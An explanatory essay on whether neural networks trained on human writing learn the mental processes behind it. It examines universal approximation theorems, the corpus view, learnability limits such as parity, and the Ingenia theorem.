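# Do neural networks trained on human writing learn the mental process behind it?

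## The claim, the opposing view and how language models are trained

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), which companies train on enormous collections of text, most of it written by humans. The models now write so much like people that philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about what they have learned from training. Some hold that a network trained to continue human writing comes to approximate the mind behind it. Others reply that the network captures patterns in the texts but none of the thinking that produced them. Mindscape's podcast interview *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026) addresses much the same question, whether the models think in some way like human beings or have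 become human-like without the internal mechanisms of human thought. Sripada, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues that their cognition is more human-like than people suppose.

One popular argument for the first view relies on universal approximation theorems, which show that networks of a given kind, if large enough, can approximate any function in a broad class as closely as one likes. According to this argument, if a mind is a function from circumstances to words, then a network can approximate it, and training the network on words that minds have produced should make it do so. Evaluating the argument requires knowing what such a network is and how it is trained.

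### Training a language model

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe neural networks as computational systems that learn a task from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and each connection between two neurons has a number called a weight. A neuron multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. The weights and the network's other adjustable numbers are its parameters, which determine the function it computes from inputs to outputs. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, reportedly had about 1.8 trillion parameters, according to *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis.

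Language models read and predict text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. For simplicity, this example treats every word in "I took an umbrella because it looked like rain" as one token. In training, the network receives "I" and predicts the next token, then receives "I took" and predicts again. When it receives "I took an umbrella because it looked like", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.6 to "rain", 0.05 to "snow" and almost 0 to "Thursday". In symbols, it computes P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it.

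The correct answer is the token the writer actually wrote. A loss function turns the network's prediction into a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.6 for "rain" gives a penalty of about 0.51, while 0.05 would have given about 3.0. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. The network's predictions improve over billions of such exercises.

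The exercise doesn't identify the writer. The sentence could come from a diary, a novel whose author made up the umbrella, or an English textbook, and the network would receive the same nine tokens each time (though the surrounding text may well reveal the source). A text's generative process is whatever produced it: a person's perceptions, beliefs and aims, along with the drafting and revising. The loss function compares the network's predictions only with the finished text.

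Most current language models are transformers, a type of network built around a mechanism called attention. For each token, attention gathers information from other tokens in the text, giving more weight to the relevant ones. In models that generate text, it normally uses only earlier tokens. To predict the word after "like", a transformer can use "umbrella", four tokens earlier, which makes "rain" a much better guess than it would be after "it looked like" alone.

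A trained model produces text one token at a time. It computes the probabilities for the next token, and a program selects either the most likely one or one drawn at random in proportion to its probability. The program appends that token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, and the process repeats. Drawing tokens at random is called sampling, and it can produce different continuations from the same opening. After "I took an umbrella because", one run may add "it" and go on to mention the weather, while another may add "my" and go on to mention the speaker's mother.

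All this describes pretraining, the first and by far the larger stage, in which a model learns to predict text from websites, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of words. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but, as Millière and Buckner note, cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they train the model further on examples of good responses and then on people's preferences. Testers compare two responses to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict which response people will like, and the developers adjust the language model to score well with the second network. They also reward models for success at tasks. In one method that The New Atlantis describes, human labellers grade every step of a model's mathematical reasoning, and those grades affect the reward.

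After post-training, the model no longer purely predicts what people on the internet would write next. This change can affect its abilities as well as its manner. The base version of GPT-4 scored 90 percent on an advanced-placement test in microeconomics and the post-trained version scored 77 percent, although the two did about equally well across a wide range of tests. The argument from universal approximation mainly concerns pretraining, because that is the stage in which the model is trained to predict human writing.

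### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument has these premises:

1. Writing is the output of a mental process that maps a person's situation to text.
2. A neural network can approximate any function.
3. Training on human text makes the network approximate that function.
4. To approximate the function is to have learned the process.

It follows that a network trained on human text has learned the mental process behind it. A function here is any rule that assigns an output to each input. Premise 1 treats the writer as such a rule. For the umbrella sentence, the input would be the writer's whole situation, including the grey sky, the memory of getting soaked last week and the friend who will read the message, and the output would be the nine words. Premise 2 is a loose statement of the universal approximation theorem and is about what networks could compute with some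 setting of their parameters. Premise 3 is about the setting that training reaches. Premise 4 is the only premise that moves from a function, which is a pairing of inputs with outputs, to the process that does the pairing.

People do argue this way, though seldom so systematically. *From Universal Function Approximators to Theory of Mind*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares a network to a silicone mould, which copies every ridge and printing flaw of the object inside it. Training likewise fits the network to its data, and a larger network captures finer detail. The essay argues that because people use language to communicate about their inner lives as well as the outer world, a network that fits language closely enough begins to model how people's minds work. On this account, training approximates "the function that generates language. That function being humanity."

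*Memetic Judo #3*, a forum essay from 2023, argues for the first premise in more detail. It reasons that humans are generally intelligent, that the human brain is a physical system, and that functions or algorithms can approximate the behaviour of any physical system, so some function must behave like a general intelligence. It adds that "neural nets (as long as they are large enough) can approximate arbitrary functions", and concludes that a language model could in principle be generally intelligent. This conclusion concerns only what is possible. To extend the argument to actual models, the essay describes training as a procedure that approximates the mechanics of every process that contributed text to the data, including human brains.

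According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), defenders of neural networks infer that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a sufficiently large network can represent it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) reports that people often cite universal approximation as the reason networks work well in practice, but it disputes this explanation.

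Another version of the argument relies only on prediction, without the theorem. *The Limit of Language Models*, another forum essay, argues that modelling is transitive, so if X models Y and Y models Z, then X models Z. The phrase "dogs are mammals" appears in text more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. Language is therefore a map of the world, though a flawed one, and a network that models language also models the world, including the people who write. The essay concludes that, in the limit, predicting text means predicting the processes that generated it. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said something similar in a 2023 interview about what it takes to predict the next token well.

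The essay qualifies this conclusion. A model can match people only to the degree that text reveals differences between them. Much of what people know has never been written down, and the whole written record might fit several different worlds equally well. If the reasoning holds, it supports premise 3 through the pressure to predict instead of the theorem, but it leaves premise 4 unchanged.

### The corpus view

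Those who reject the conclusion usually argue that a language model, which is pretrained only on a corpus (a collection of texts), learns to model that corpus, "but not by possessing or modelling the capacities that gave rise to it" (Klein, 2025, *What Do Language Models Model?*). The best-known slogan for this family of views is "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues.

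The corpus view explains a model's fluency by the richness of its training data. On this view, people have written about umbrellas, forecasts and wet afternoons so often that the regularities in those texts are enough for a model to continue the example sentence with "rain", without working the way the writer's mind did. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful version, in which sceptics say that models interpolate, meaning that they handle cases similar enough to their training examples and become unreliable on less similar ones. A model does not have to look up stored sentences to do this.

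In *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, Veres (2021) proposes replacing the term "language model" with "corpus model", and uses computer code to argue for the change. Networks trained to predict tokens can write working programs. The designers of a programming language define its syntax with explicit rules, in a notation that owes much to Noam Chomsky's grammars for human languages. If a network's success with English showed that English has no underlying rules, its success with code would show the same about code, which is absurd. Veres infers that a network's performance, however good, is not evidence about the system behind the examples, and that the model should be named after the corpus it was trained on.

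Other defenders don't find this disappointing. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) follows the linguist Mańczak, who defines a language as the totality of what people say and write. By that definition, a network trained on text models language successfully without having to reproduce a mind, because it is "a direct model of textual corpus".

The training objective alone does not show that the corpus view is right. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring, from the fact that a model was pretrained to predict tokens, that predicting tokens is all it does. The task that shaped a system does not fully describe the system, and the inference also leaves out post-training. Klein, who defends a form of the corpus view, agrees that such dismissals are too easy, since one could equally say that a brain only sloshes chemicals around.

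### What "learning the process" could mean

The claim that a model has learned the process behind human writing might mean any of four things, and a person can accept one while denying the rest. Some of the disagreement comes from this ambiguity.

The most modest reading is that the model matches human outputs. Suppose seven in ten people who wrote "I took an umbrella because it looked like" continued with "rain". A model that matches them gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 and is equally accurate for other openings. If learning the process means only this, premise 4 restates premise 3. On any stronger reading, premise 4 is a further claim that needs its own support.

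A second possible meaning is that the model represents the writer's state. When the umbrella sentence appears in the diary, its writer believes that rain is coming and is perhaps irritated at having to carry the umbrella. States like these, which shape a text without appearing in it, are called latent variables. A model would represent one if something inside it tracked the writer's belief or mood and affected its predictions. In an early example recounted in The New Atlantis, Alec Radford of OpenAI trained a network in 2017 to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. He found that it had also become very good at telling angry reviews from happy ones, because a reviewer's mood helps to predict the wording. But a network, like a reader, can detect anger without having gone through whatever made the reviewer angry.

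A third and stronger claim is that the model runs the same steps as the writer. The forum essay *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* distinguishes this from successful prediction. A person can work out in their head what a short Python program will print. The computer gets the same result very differently, by translating the program into machine instructions and executing them one at a time. The essay also considers a network trained only on the logs that computer programs write as they run. The network might predict the next line by building a model of the program and running it, or by interpolating between the many logs it has memorised, so a correct prediction would not show which method it used.

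Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, the underlying ability. Millière and Buckner treat performance as evidence of competence, but hold that further findings can overturn that evidence. A model that passes a test but fails when someone trivially rewords it may have picked up on shallow cues. They therefore recommend testing models on new material with careful controls, and studying the mechanisms inside the models directly.

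Finally, the claim may be that the model understands what the words mean. The diarist knows what rain is from having stood in it. A model trained only on text has learned how "rain" relates to "umbrella", "forecast", "wet" and many thousands of other words. *Language Models Model Language* argues that those relations are enough to infer meaning in the vast majority of cases. Someone who thinks understanding "rain" requires some contact with rain could accept that a model predicts every word the diarist writes and still deny that it understands the sentence about the umbrella.

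## What the universal approximation theorem proves

The universal approximation theorem has several conditions that premise 2 leaves out. George Cybenko proved an early form of it in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published another that year. Mathematicians have since proved similar results for many kinds of network, but the classic version applies to a network far simpler than a language model.

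### The theorem and its conditions

The network has a single layer of neurons, the hidden layer, between its input and its output. Its input x is a list of d numbers. Each hidden neuron has weights w, an added constant b and a fixed function σ, called the activation function. The output is a weighted sum over the m hidden neurons:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states the theorem in its modern form. Suppose the activation function σ is continuous and not a polynomial, and let K be a compact set of inputs. Then for every continuous function g on K and every ε > 0, there is some number of neurons m and some choice of weights for which the network's output f(x) is within ε of g(x) at every point x in K.

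A continuous function has no jumps. Suppose the target function is 0 for temperatures below freezing and 1 for temperatures above. A network with a continuous activation function cannot stay within 0.1 of that target on both sides of the jump, because its output is continuous and has to pass through the values in between.

The theorem's guarantee holds only on a compact set, which is one that is closed and bounded, like the numbers from 0 to 1 with both ends included. ReLU, a common activation function, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is a line with a finite number of bends, and it stays straight after the last bend. Such a network can approximate a sine wave over any bounded stretch chosen in advance, but not over the whole number line.

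The condition on polynomials comes from a 1993 paper by Moshe Leshno and colleagues. If σ(z) were z², every such network, however wide, would compute a polynomial of degree at most 2, which can't closely approximate a wave with several peaks. Any continuous activation function that isn't a polynomial avoids this problem.

The theorem also puts no limit on m. The network depends on the target function and the allowed error, and it may be enormous. No single network approximates every function. Halverson (2026) points out in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture notes for physicists, that the theorem gives neither the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy nor a way to find their weights, so whether training finds them is a separate question.

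### Building a function out of steps

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with neurons that output 0 until their input reaches a threshold and 1 from then on. Suppose a diarist's chance of taking an umbrella is x², where x is the share of the sky that clouds cover. A network can approximate this with three neurons whose thresholds are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, where x² is 0.0625, 0.25 and 0.5625. Starting from 0, each neuron's output weight is the rise in x² since the previous threshold, so the weights are 0.0625, 0.1875 and 0.3125. When clouds cover 0.6 of the sky, the first two neurons are on and the network outputs 0.0625 + 0.1875 = 0.25. The true value is 0.36, so the approximation is poor, but with 1,000 equal steps the error would never exceed 0.002.

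In general, with thresholds x₁, x₂ and so on, and with H for the step function, Zhao writes the network as

ĝ(x) = g(0) + Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ₋₁)) H(x − xᵢ)

At any x, the increments add up to the target's value at the last threshold x passed. A continuous function on a compact set changes little between thresholds that are close enough together, so the error shrinks as the steps get narrower.

Smooth activation functions also work. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a large weight makes it so steep that it is nearly a step. As Halverson explains, subtracting a step from one that rises slightly earlier leaves a bump, which is nearly zero outside a short interval. Bumps of the right heights, placed side by side, can approximate any continuous curve.

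When there are several inputs, a hidden neuron responds only to a weighted sum of them, so its step extends along a whole line or plane and doesn't enclose a small region. One way to produce a localised bump is to multiply cosine waves that run in different directions. The identity cos x cos y = ½[cos(x + y) + cos(x − y)] turns the product into a sum of terms that hidden neurons can compute, because each term depends on one weighted sum of the inputs.

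The finished network is a list of the target's values at many points. Zhao calls the construction in several dimensions essentially a lookup table. The construction uses only those values, not the process that produced them, so the three weights are the same whether the diarist takes an umbrella out of caution or out of habit.

### What the approximation costs

Suppose a target function on [0,1] changes by at most 1 per unit of input, and the allowed error is 0.01. Zhao's construction uses the target's value at the left edge of each cell, so the cells can be at most 0.01 wide, and 100 of them cover the interval. Using the value at the midpoint allows cells 0.02 wide, because every point is then within 0.01 of a midpoint, so 50 cells are enough.

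With ten inputs, the cells become ten-dimensional boxes. If the target changes by no more than the largest change in any single input, the same grid needs 50¹⁰ boxes, or about 9.8 × 10¹⁶. Storing one number per box would take about 54,000 times as many numbers as GPT-4 reportedly has parameters.

Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Zhao argues that it affects other constructions besides the grid. A function that is merely continuous may vary independently in every box, so any method that keeps the error small everywhere has to account for every box.

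Targets with more structure can need far fewer neurons. In 1993 Andrew Barron proved a bound for functions that consist mainly of slow waves. With m hidden neurons, the average squared error is at most CB²/m, where B measures how much fast oscillation the function contains and C depends on matters such as the size of the domain. If CB² is 1, then 10,000 neurons bring the typical error down to 0.01, whether there is one input or there are ten. (B can itself grow with the number of inputs, and a small average error still permits large errors in places.)

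Another result matters more for the question about minds. In *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) treat the target as something an algorithm computes from elementary operations, such as adding two numbers or taking the larger of them. They replace each operation with a small block of neurons and connect the blocks in the same pattern as the operations. The size of the resulting network depends on the complexity of the best algorithm for the target, not just on the target's smoothness.

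The square-root function and the jagged path of a particle in random motion are equally smooth by the standard measure, so the older theory gives the same bound for both, a network size that grows as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error. But a short algorithm can compute the square root, and the new bound for it grows only as 1/ε. At an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100 neurons instead of 10,000. The saving is much larger for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of k towns. Bounds that use only smoothness grow as ε to the power −ck², for some constant c, while the bound that uses the algorithm grows as log(1/ε). Tightening the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 squares the first quantity and doubles the second.

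This is the best support approximation theory offers for premise 2. If some reasonably compact procedure turns a writer's circumstances into words, a network of comparable size could compute it, and the astronomical numbers from the grid don't apply. But nobody has such a procedure to translate into neurons. Also, the network in the proof copies the algorithm's steps because the mathematicians built it that way, and another network could be just as accurate without copying them.

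The same paper shows that, under mild conditions, a family of feedforward networks is universal if and only if it includes at least one non-affine operation, meaning one that does more than take weighted sums and add constants. Kratsios and colleagues therefore call approximation power "a baseline rather than a differentiator". Almost every architecture has it, including many that nobody has trained to write well.

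### The version for transformers

Language models take sequences of tokens, which the one-hidden-layer theorem doesn't address directly. *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar theorem for transformers. A transformer first converts each token into a list of d numbers, so a text of n tokens becomes a d × n grid of numbers. For any continuous function from a compact set of such grids to grids of the same size, and any error ε > 0, some transformer approximates the function to within ε.

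The transformer needs positional encodings, extra numbers that mark each token's position. Without them, reordering the input would only reorder the output, so the network would produce the same output for "dog" in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

The guarantee is weaker than the classic one in some respects. The sequence length is fixed in advance, and the error is averaged over the whole domain, so the network may be badly wrong in a small region. The theorem also concerns transformers that, unlike most models that generate text, attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. But each layer can be tiny, with two attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) and four hidden neurons, since all the extra capacity comes from adding layers.

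The proof begins like the one with steps, by dividing the domain into small cubes and replacing the target with a function that is constant on each cube. A simplified transformer then reproduces that function. Its attention layers compute what Yun and colleagues call a contextual mapping, which assigns each token a number that depends on the entire sequence and is different for every token in every sequence. In their example, the word "I" must receive different numbers in "I am happy" and "I am Bob", because the correct output for it may differ. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, then convert each number into the required output. Finally, Yun and colleagues show that an ordinary transformer can approximate the simplified one as closely as needed.

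The attention layers compute an address and the feed-forward layers output the entry at that address, so this is again a lookup table. If the cubes have sides of length δ, the contextual mapping alone takes (1/δ)ᵈ + 1 attention layers. With δ at 0.1 and only ten numbers per token, that is about ten billion layers, while GPT-3, from 2020, had 96. The proof shows that nothing in the architecture prevents transformers from approximating such functions, but it doesn't show how a trained transformer works.

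### Text as a finite set

The theorem proves even less about text than about continuous quantities, because there are only finitely many texts of a given length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ possible ten-token contexts, or about 9.8 × 10⁴⁶. The target function gives each context a probability for every possible next token.

Every such target meets the theorem's conditions. A finite set of points is compact, and any assignment of probabilities to those points is continuous because the points are isolated. A large enough network could therefore approximate even probabilities chosen by rolling dice, so that "Thursday" followed some descriptions of grey skies and "rain" followed others for no reason. The theorem would also apply if the tokens belonged to a language that nobody speaks, because it does not depend on what they mean.

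A table with one row per context would satisfy the theorem perfectly, and so would a program that worked as a writer's mind does and gave the same probabilities. Philosophers have long used imaginary tables like this as examples of intelligent behaviour without intelligence. The theorem is equally true of networks that share the writer's process and networks that share only its answers, so premise 2 of the four-premise argument cannot support premise 4.

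Nobody could build the table, because it would hold about 4.9 × 10⁵¹ probabilities and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Ten trillion tokens of training text would contain at most one in 10³⁴ of the possible contexts. A real language model must therefore get most of its answers in some other way, with far fewer parameters than the table has entries. This is a reason to doubt the crudest version of the corpus view, on which a model simply stores text. The reason comes from counting, not from the theorem, and neither one shows what the model does instead, which might be anything from applying rough rules of thumb to using a detailed model of the person writing.

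The theorem also concerns functions of the network's own inputs, and a language model's only input is the preceding text. In premise 1, the writer's function takes the writer's circumstances as input. Even a perfect approximation would therefore be of a different function, the one from preceding text to next token.

### Universal computation before any training

Yun and colleagues note that universal approximation and universal computation don't imply each other, though people sometimes confuse them. A universal computer is a single machine that can carry out any computation, given the right program and enough memory. Universal approximation, by contrast, may require a new network for each new target.

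A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of sequential steps for each token it produces. According to Halverson, this means that it provably cannot solve some inherently sequential problems in a single pass. The approximation theorem avoids this limit because it fixes the input length and then allows as many layers as necessary. An actual model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate tokens and reading them back, which gives it more steps.

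In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) proved that this process of writing and rereading is enough for universal computation. They used a Lag system, an old and very simple kind of computer that follows rules for extending a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds the one or two symbols the rule gives to the end of the string, and moves along by one symbol. A Lag system with 1,857 rules can imitate a universal computer, so a language model that follows all of those rules correctly can too, as long as there is room for the text to grow. The researchers searched for a system prompt, or set of standing instructions, that would make one version of Meta's Llama 4 follow every rule, and they found one.

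They then repeated the demonstration with networks whose weights were random and frozen. Around each network they trained an encoder, which translates the Lag system's symbols into inputs for the network, and a decoder, which translates its outputs back. Networks above a certain size, which depended on the architecture, also carried out all 1,857 rules. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program but no more powerful as a computer, since a trained model can take instructions in English instead of a specially made code.

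The random networks did need that code, and finding it required separate training. Even so, the result undercuts any argument that a network has learned human mental processes because it is universal. A network never trained on human writing can, in principle, run any algorithm, including whatever algorithm might reproduce a person's thinking, and so can a laptop. If training on human writing gives a model something of the writer's mind, it must be something other than the capacity to run any algorithm.

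### Whether universality makes success uninformative

Some linguists use the same theorem to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. *The simple reason LLMs are not scientific models* (Collins, 2024) argues that language models belong to a class of universal function approximators "whose representations are therefore arbitrary". Collins compares them to Fourier series, which can reproduce almost any curve by adding up enough sine waves. The sine waves reveal little about what produced the curve, and on this view the contents of a language model reveal little about what produced the text it was trained on.

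Jon Rawski and Lucie Baumont made a related argument in 2023 with an example from astronomy. As Fulton (2023) summarises it in *Language Models, Theory, and Tools*, the Earth-centred model of the solar system predicted the planets' paths well, while the Sun-centred one "predicted worse, yet explained far more". Futrell and Mahowald (2026) spell out the comparison in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* before they reject it. Ptolemy's model used epicycles, which are circles whose centres move along other circles. Enough epicycles can approximate any path, so their success with the planets was no evidence about how planets move. By the same reasoning, if networks can approximate anything, their success with language is no evidence about language.

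This is correct about architectures, and it counts against the popular argument as much as against linguists who want to learn from the models. The fact that a transformer could fit English doesn't show anything special about English or its speakers. But Collins's conclusion is about the representations inside language models, and those depend on training. A property of the whole family of possible networks doesn't settle what one trained network contains. Similarly, the text in a particular notebook isn't arbitrary just because the notebook could hold any text.

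The comparison with Fourier series is also imperfect. A Fourier series uses the same sine waves for every curve, and fitting changes only how much of each wave goes into the sum. Training a network normally changes the hidden neurons too, so its building blocks depend on the data. Even epicycles were less arbitrary than the comparison suggests. In Ptolemy's system, the main epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn all turn in step with the Sun, because each one reproduces the Earth's yearly motion. Although the theory was wrong, an astronomer could extract information about the real solar system from its fitted parts.

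Futrell and Mahowald similarly reply that what trained models actually learn is informative. One of their examples is subject-verb agreement in sentences that begin "The keys to the cabinet", where the correct verb is "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. In tests, GPT-2, a model from 2019, always gave the grammatical verb the higher probability when the subject was plural, and did so 79 percent of the time when it was singular. People get such sentences right about 85 percent of the time. To choose the right verb, a model has to track which noun is the subject and cannot rely on the nearest one.

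Futrell and Mahowald also use Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's Contravariance Principle as a reason to expect some resemblance between models and people. An easy problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, has dozens of solutions. A hard problem that imposes many constraints at once probably has few, so two systems that both solve it are likely to have something in common. Futrell and Mahowald think language is this kind of problem, but the principle doesn't prove anything about a particular model. They acknowledge that models train on vastly more text than a child hears, and that some models get right answers through shortcuts that happen to work on the test sentences.

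Ladyman and Nefdt also disagree with Collins, arguing in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that language models are scientific models, and good ones for certain aspects of human language. Even if they are right, language models could still be poor models of a writer's mind, since a model that is good for one purpose can be useless for another.

The most direct evidence that networks do not settle arbitrarily on one of the rules that fit their data is an experiment by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues, which Futrell and Mahowald describe. They trained transformers on English-like text in which the subject always stood right next to its verb. Two rules fitted this text equally well: the verb agrees with its subject, or with the nearest noun before it. The researchers tested the models on sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", where the nearest-noun rule would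 require "are". The models preferred the verb that agreed with the subject, as people do, although their training text contained no sentences of that kind. A large enough network could represent either rule, so universality cannot explain why training led to this one.

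## Whether training finds the function

A network could fail to learn a writer's function in three ways. There may be no setting of its parameters that computes the function well. A good setting may exist, but training may never reach it. Or training may reach a setting that fits the training text but does badly on new text. The universal approximation theorem rules out only the first failure, because it concerns expressivity, the range of functions that networks can compute. Premise 3 of the popular argument requires learnability, meaning that a training method can find a good setting with a feasible amount of data and computation.

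The person who built the network that approximated the diarist's chance of taking an umbrella already knew that the chance was x² and calculated the weights from that formula. A training method, by contrast, would have to find the thresholds and weights using only a record of the cloud cover on past days and whether the diarist took the umbrella.

The standard training method is gradient descent. For each parameter, it calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if the parameter changed slightly. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

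θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes and η is the step size. Suppose a network has one parameter, θ, and its loss is (θ − 3)². At θ = 0 the slope is −6, so with a step size of 0.1 the parameter moves to 0.6 and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. With enough steps, θ gets arbitrarily close to 3. Developers train language models with refined versions of this method, which adjust billions of parameters and estimate the slopes from a fresh batch of text at each step. Because the method uses only the slopes at the current setting, it makes little progress where the loss is nearly flat, even if a far better setting exists elsewhere.

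### A function that networks can represent but not learn

A parity function is like a lamp with 100 switches. The lamp is on when an odd number of the switches in some secret group are on, and the other switches do nothing. A modest network can compute any such function exactly by adding up the switches in the group and passing the total through a zigzag function that is low for even numbers and high for odd ones. But *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) explains that gradient descent cannot learn the whole class of parity functions in a feasible number of steps. The number of steps needed grows faster than any fixed power of the number of switches.

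Partial knowledge of the secret group doesn't improve the network's predictions. Suppose the group has 40 switches and the network has correctly identified 39 of them. The missing switch reverses the lamp whenever it is on, so if the switches are set at random, the network is right only half the time. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible groups, and the slopes give almost no indication of which is the right one. Michael Kearns proved in the 1990s that no method that learns only from averages over the data can learn all parities efficiently, and gradient descent learns from such averages. It fails even though the data contain the answer. An ordinary algorithm can usually solve for the secret group easily after slightly more than 100 examples, by treating each example as an equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

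Furman and colleagues also studied the obstacle in tree tensor networks, which are simplified networks that can still compute parity. They found very flat saddle points, where a path leads downhill but the loss is almost level in every direction. Near an ordinary saddle point, the possible reduction in loss grows with the square of the distance moved. For the parity of 64 bits, they identified a half-learned solution near which the reduction is at most proportional to the 33rd power of the distance, so halving the distance cuts that limit by a factor of about 8.6 billion. They also proved that, if the parameters are no larger than they need to be, these networks have no local minima where every small change makes the loss worse although a better setting exists farther away.

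The theorem establishes that gradient descent fails on some members of a class, but most could still be easy, so it doesn't show that human text is hard to learn. Partial knowledge also improves predictions of text, which isn't true of parity. A network that has learned only that "it looked like" often comes before a noun already predicts the end of the umbrella sentence better than chance, and connecting "umbrella" with weather improves the prediction again. Each step lowers the loss, so gradient descent has a slope to follow. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of transformers trained on text fell smoothly as they added parameters, data and computation.

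Some text, such as encrypted messages, resembles parity, but a model can fail on it and still predict almost everything else. Parity itself becomes easy to learn if the training text shows the intermediate steps. If each example lists the running result after every switch, a network only has to learn whether each switch reverses the result.

### Solutions that differ from the one in the proof

Training can also succeed without finding the network that an existence proof describes. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (Mejri, 2026) presents a small network-like system for applying "if … then" rules, such as "if the sky is grey and the pressure is falling, then rain is likely". The system starts from some facts and applies the rules repeatedly until nothing new follows. Mejri proved that for every set of such rules, a formula gives parameters that make the system derive exactly the right conclusions,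 provided it stops within a certain (usually very large) number of rounds.

The constructed weights are easy to read. Each rule has its own row of weights, close to 1 for the rule's conditions and close to 0 for everything else. The rule about rain has two conditions, so its threshold is 1.5, which the weighted sum exceeds only when both are true. Mejri tested the constructed parameters on four sets of rules, the largest with 648 rules about 504 propositions. The system made no errors across 2,000 starting sets of facts.

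Mejri then trained the system by gradient descent. Its trained parameters were far from the constructed ones, and its rows of weights did not match the conditions of individual rules. Yet its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data "can be substantial". Mejri suggests that training spreads the rules across many weights instead of storing one rule in each row. This is a brief observation about an unusual system, and the comparison of parameters is crude, since the same rules stored in a different order could also look far from the construction. Still, it illustrates why proving that some network reproduces a writer's reasoning would not show that a trained network does.

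### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious attempt to prove that training must fail. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions to build human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that people might show in it, and the data contain no errors or bias. The engineer can draw as many pairs as time allows and use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

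Van Rooij and colleagues call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of human-like behaviours in situation s. The engineer has to find, with some non-negligible probability, an algorithm A of limited size for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The first term on the right is the success rate of random choice. The second is a margin that depends on n, the number of bits needed to describe a situation, and it may be as small as 1/n² or 1/n³. If people would do two of eight possible things in each situation, random choice succeeds 25 percent of the time. With 100-bit situations and a margin of 1/n², the engineer's algorithm needs to succeed only 25.01 percent of the time.

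To show that even this is intractable, they use another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is random pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It is guaranteed that either some efficient program below a given size always predicts y from x, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable under standard assumptions in computer science.

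The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning could be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone with such a method would treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, run the method several times, test each resulting algorithm on fresh pairs, and keep the most accurate one. If a perfect program exists, the method will almost certainly find an algorithm that does better than chance in one of its runs. If no program of that size does better than chance, none of the algorithms it finds will pass the test. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

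Van Rooij and colleagues named this result the Ingenia theorem and used it to argue that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of it, such as language. They call today's systems "decoys" that seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. If they are right, no feasible amount of training on human behaviour could make premise 3 true.

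### What the theorem leaves out

The proof's weak point is its data. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, observes that the proof runs the learning method on whatever pairs Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and these need not have anything to do with people. The proof therefore rules out only a method that can learn from every distribution a fast process could generate. A method that learned from human behaviour but failed on most other data would be consistent with the theorem. Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper.

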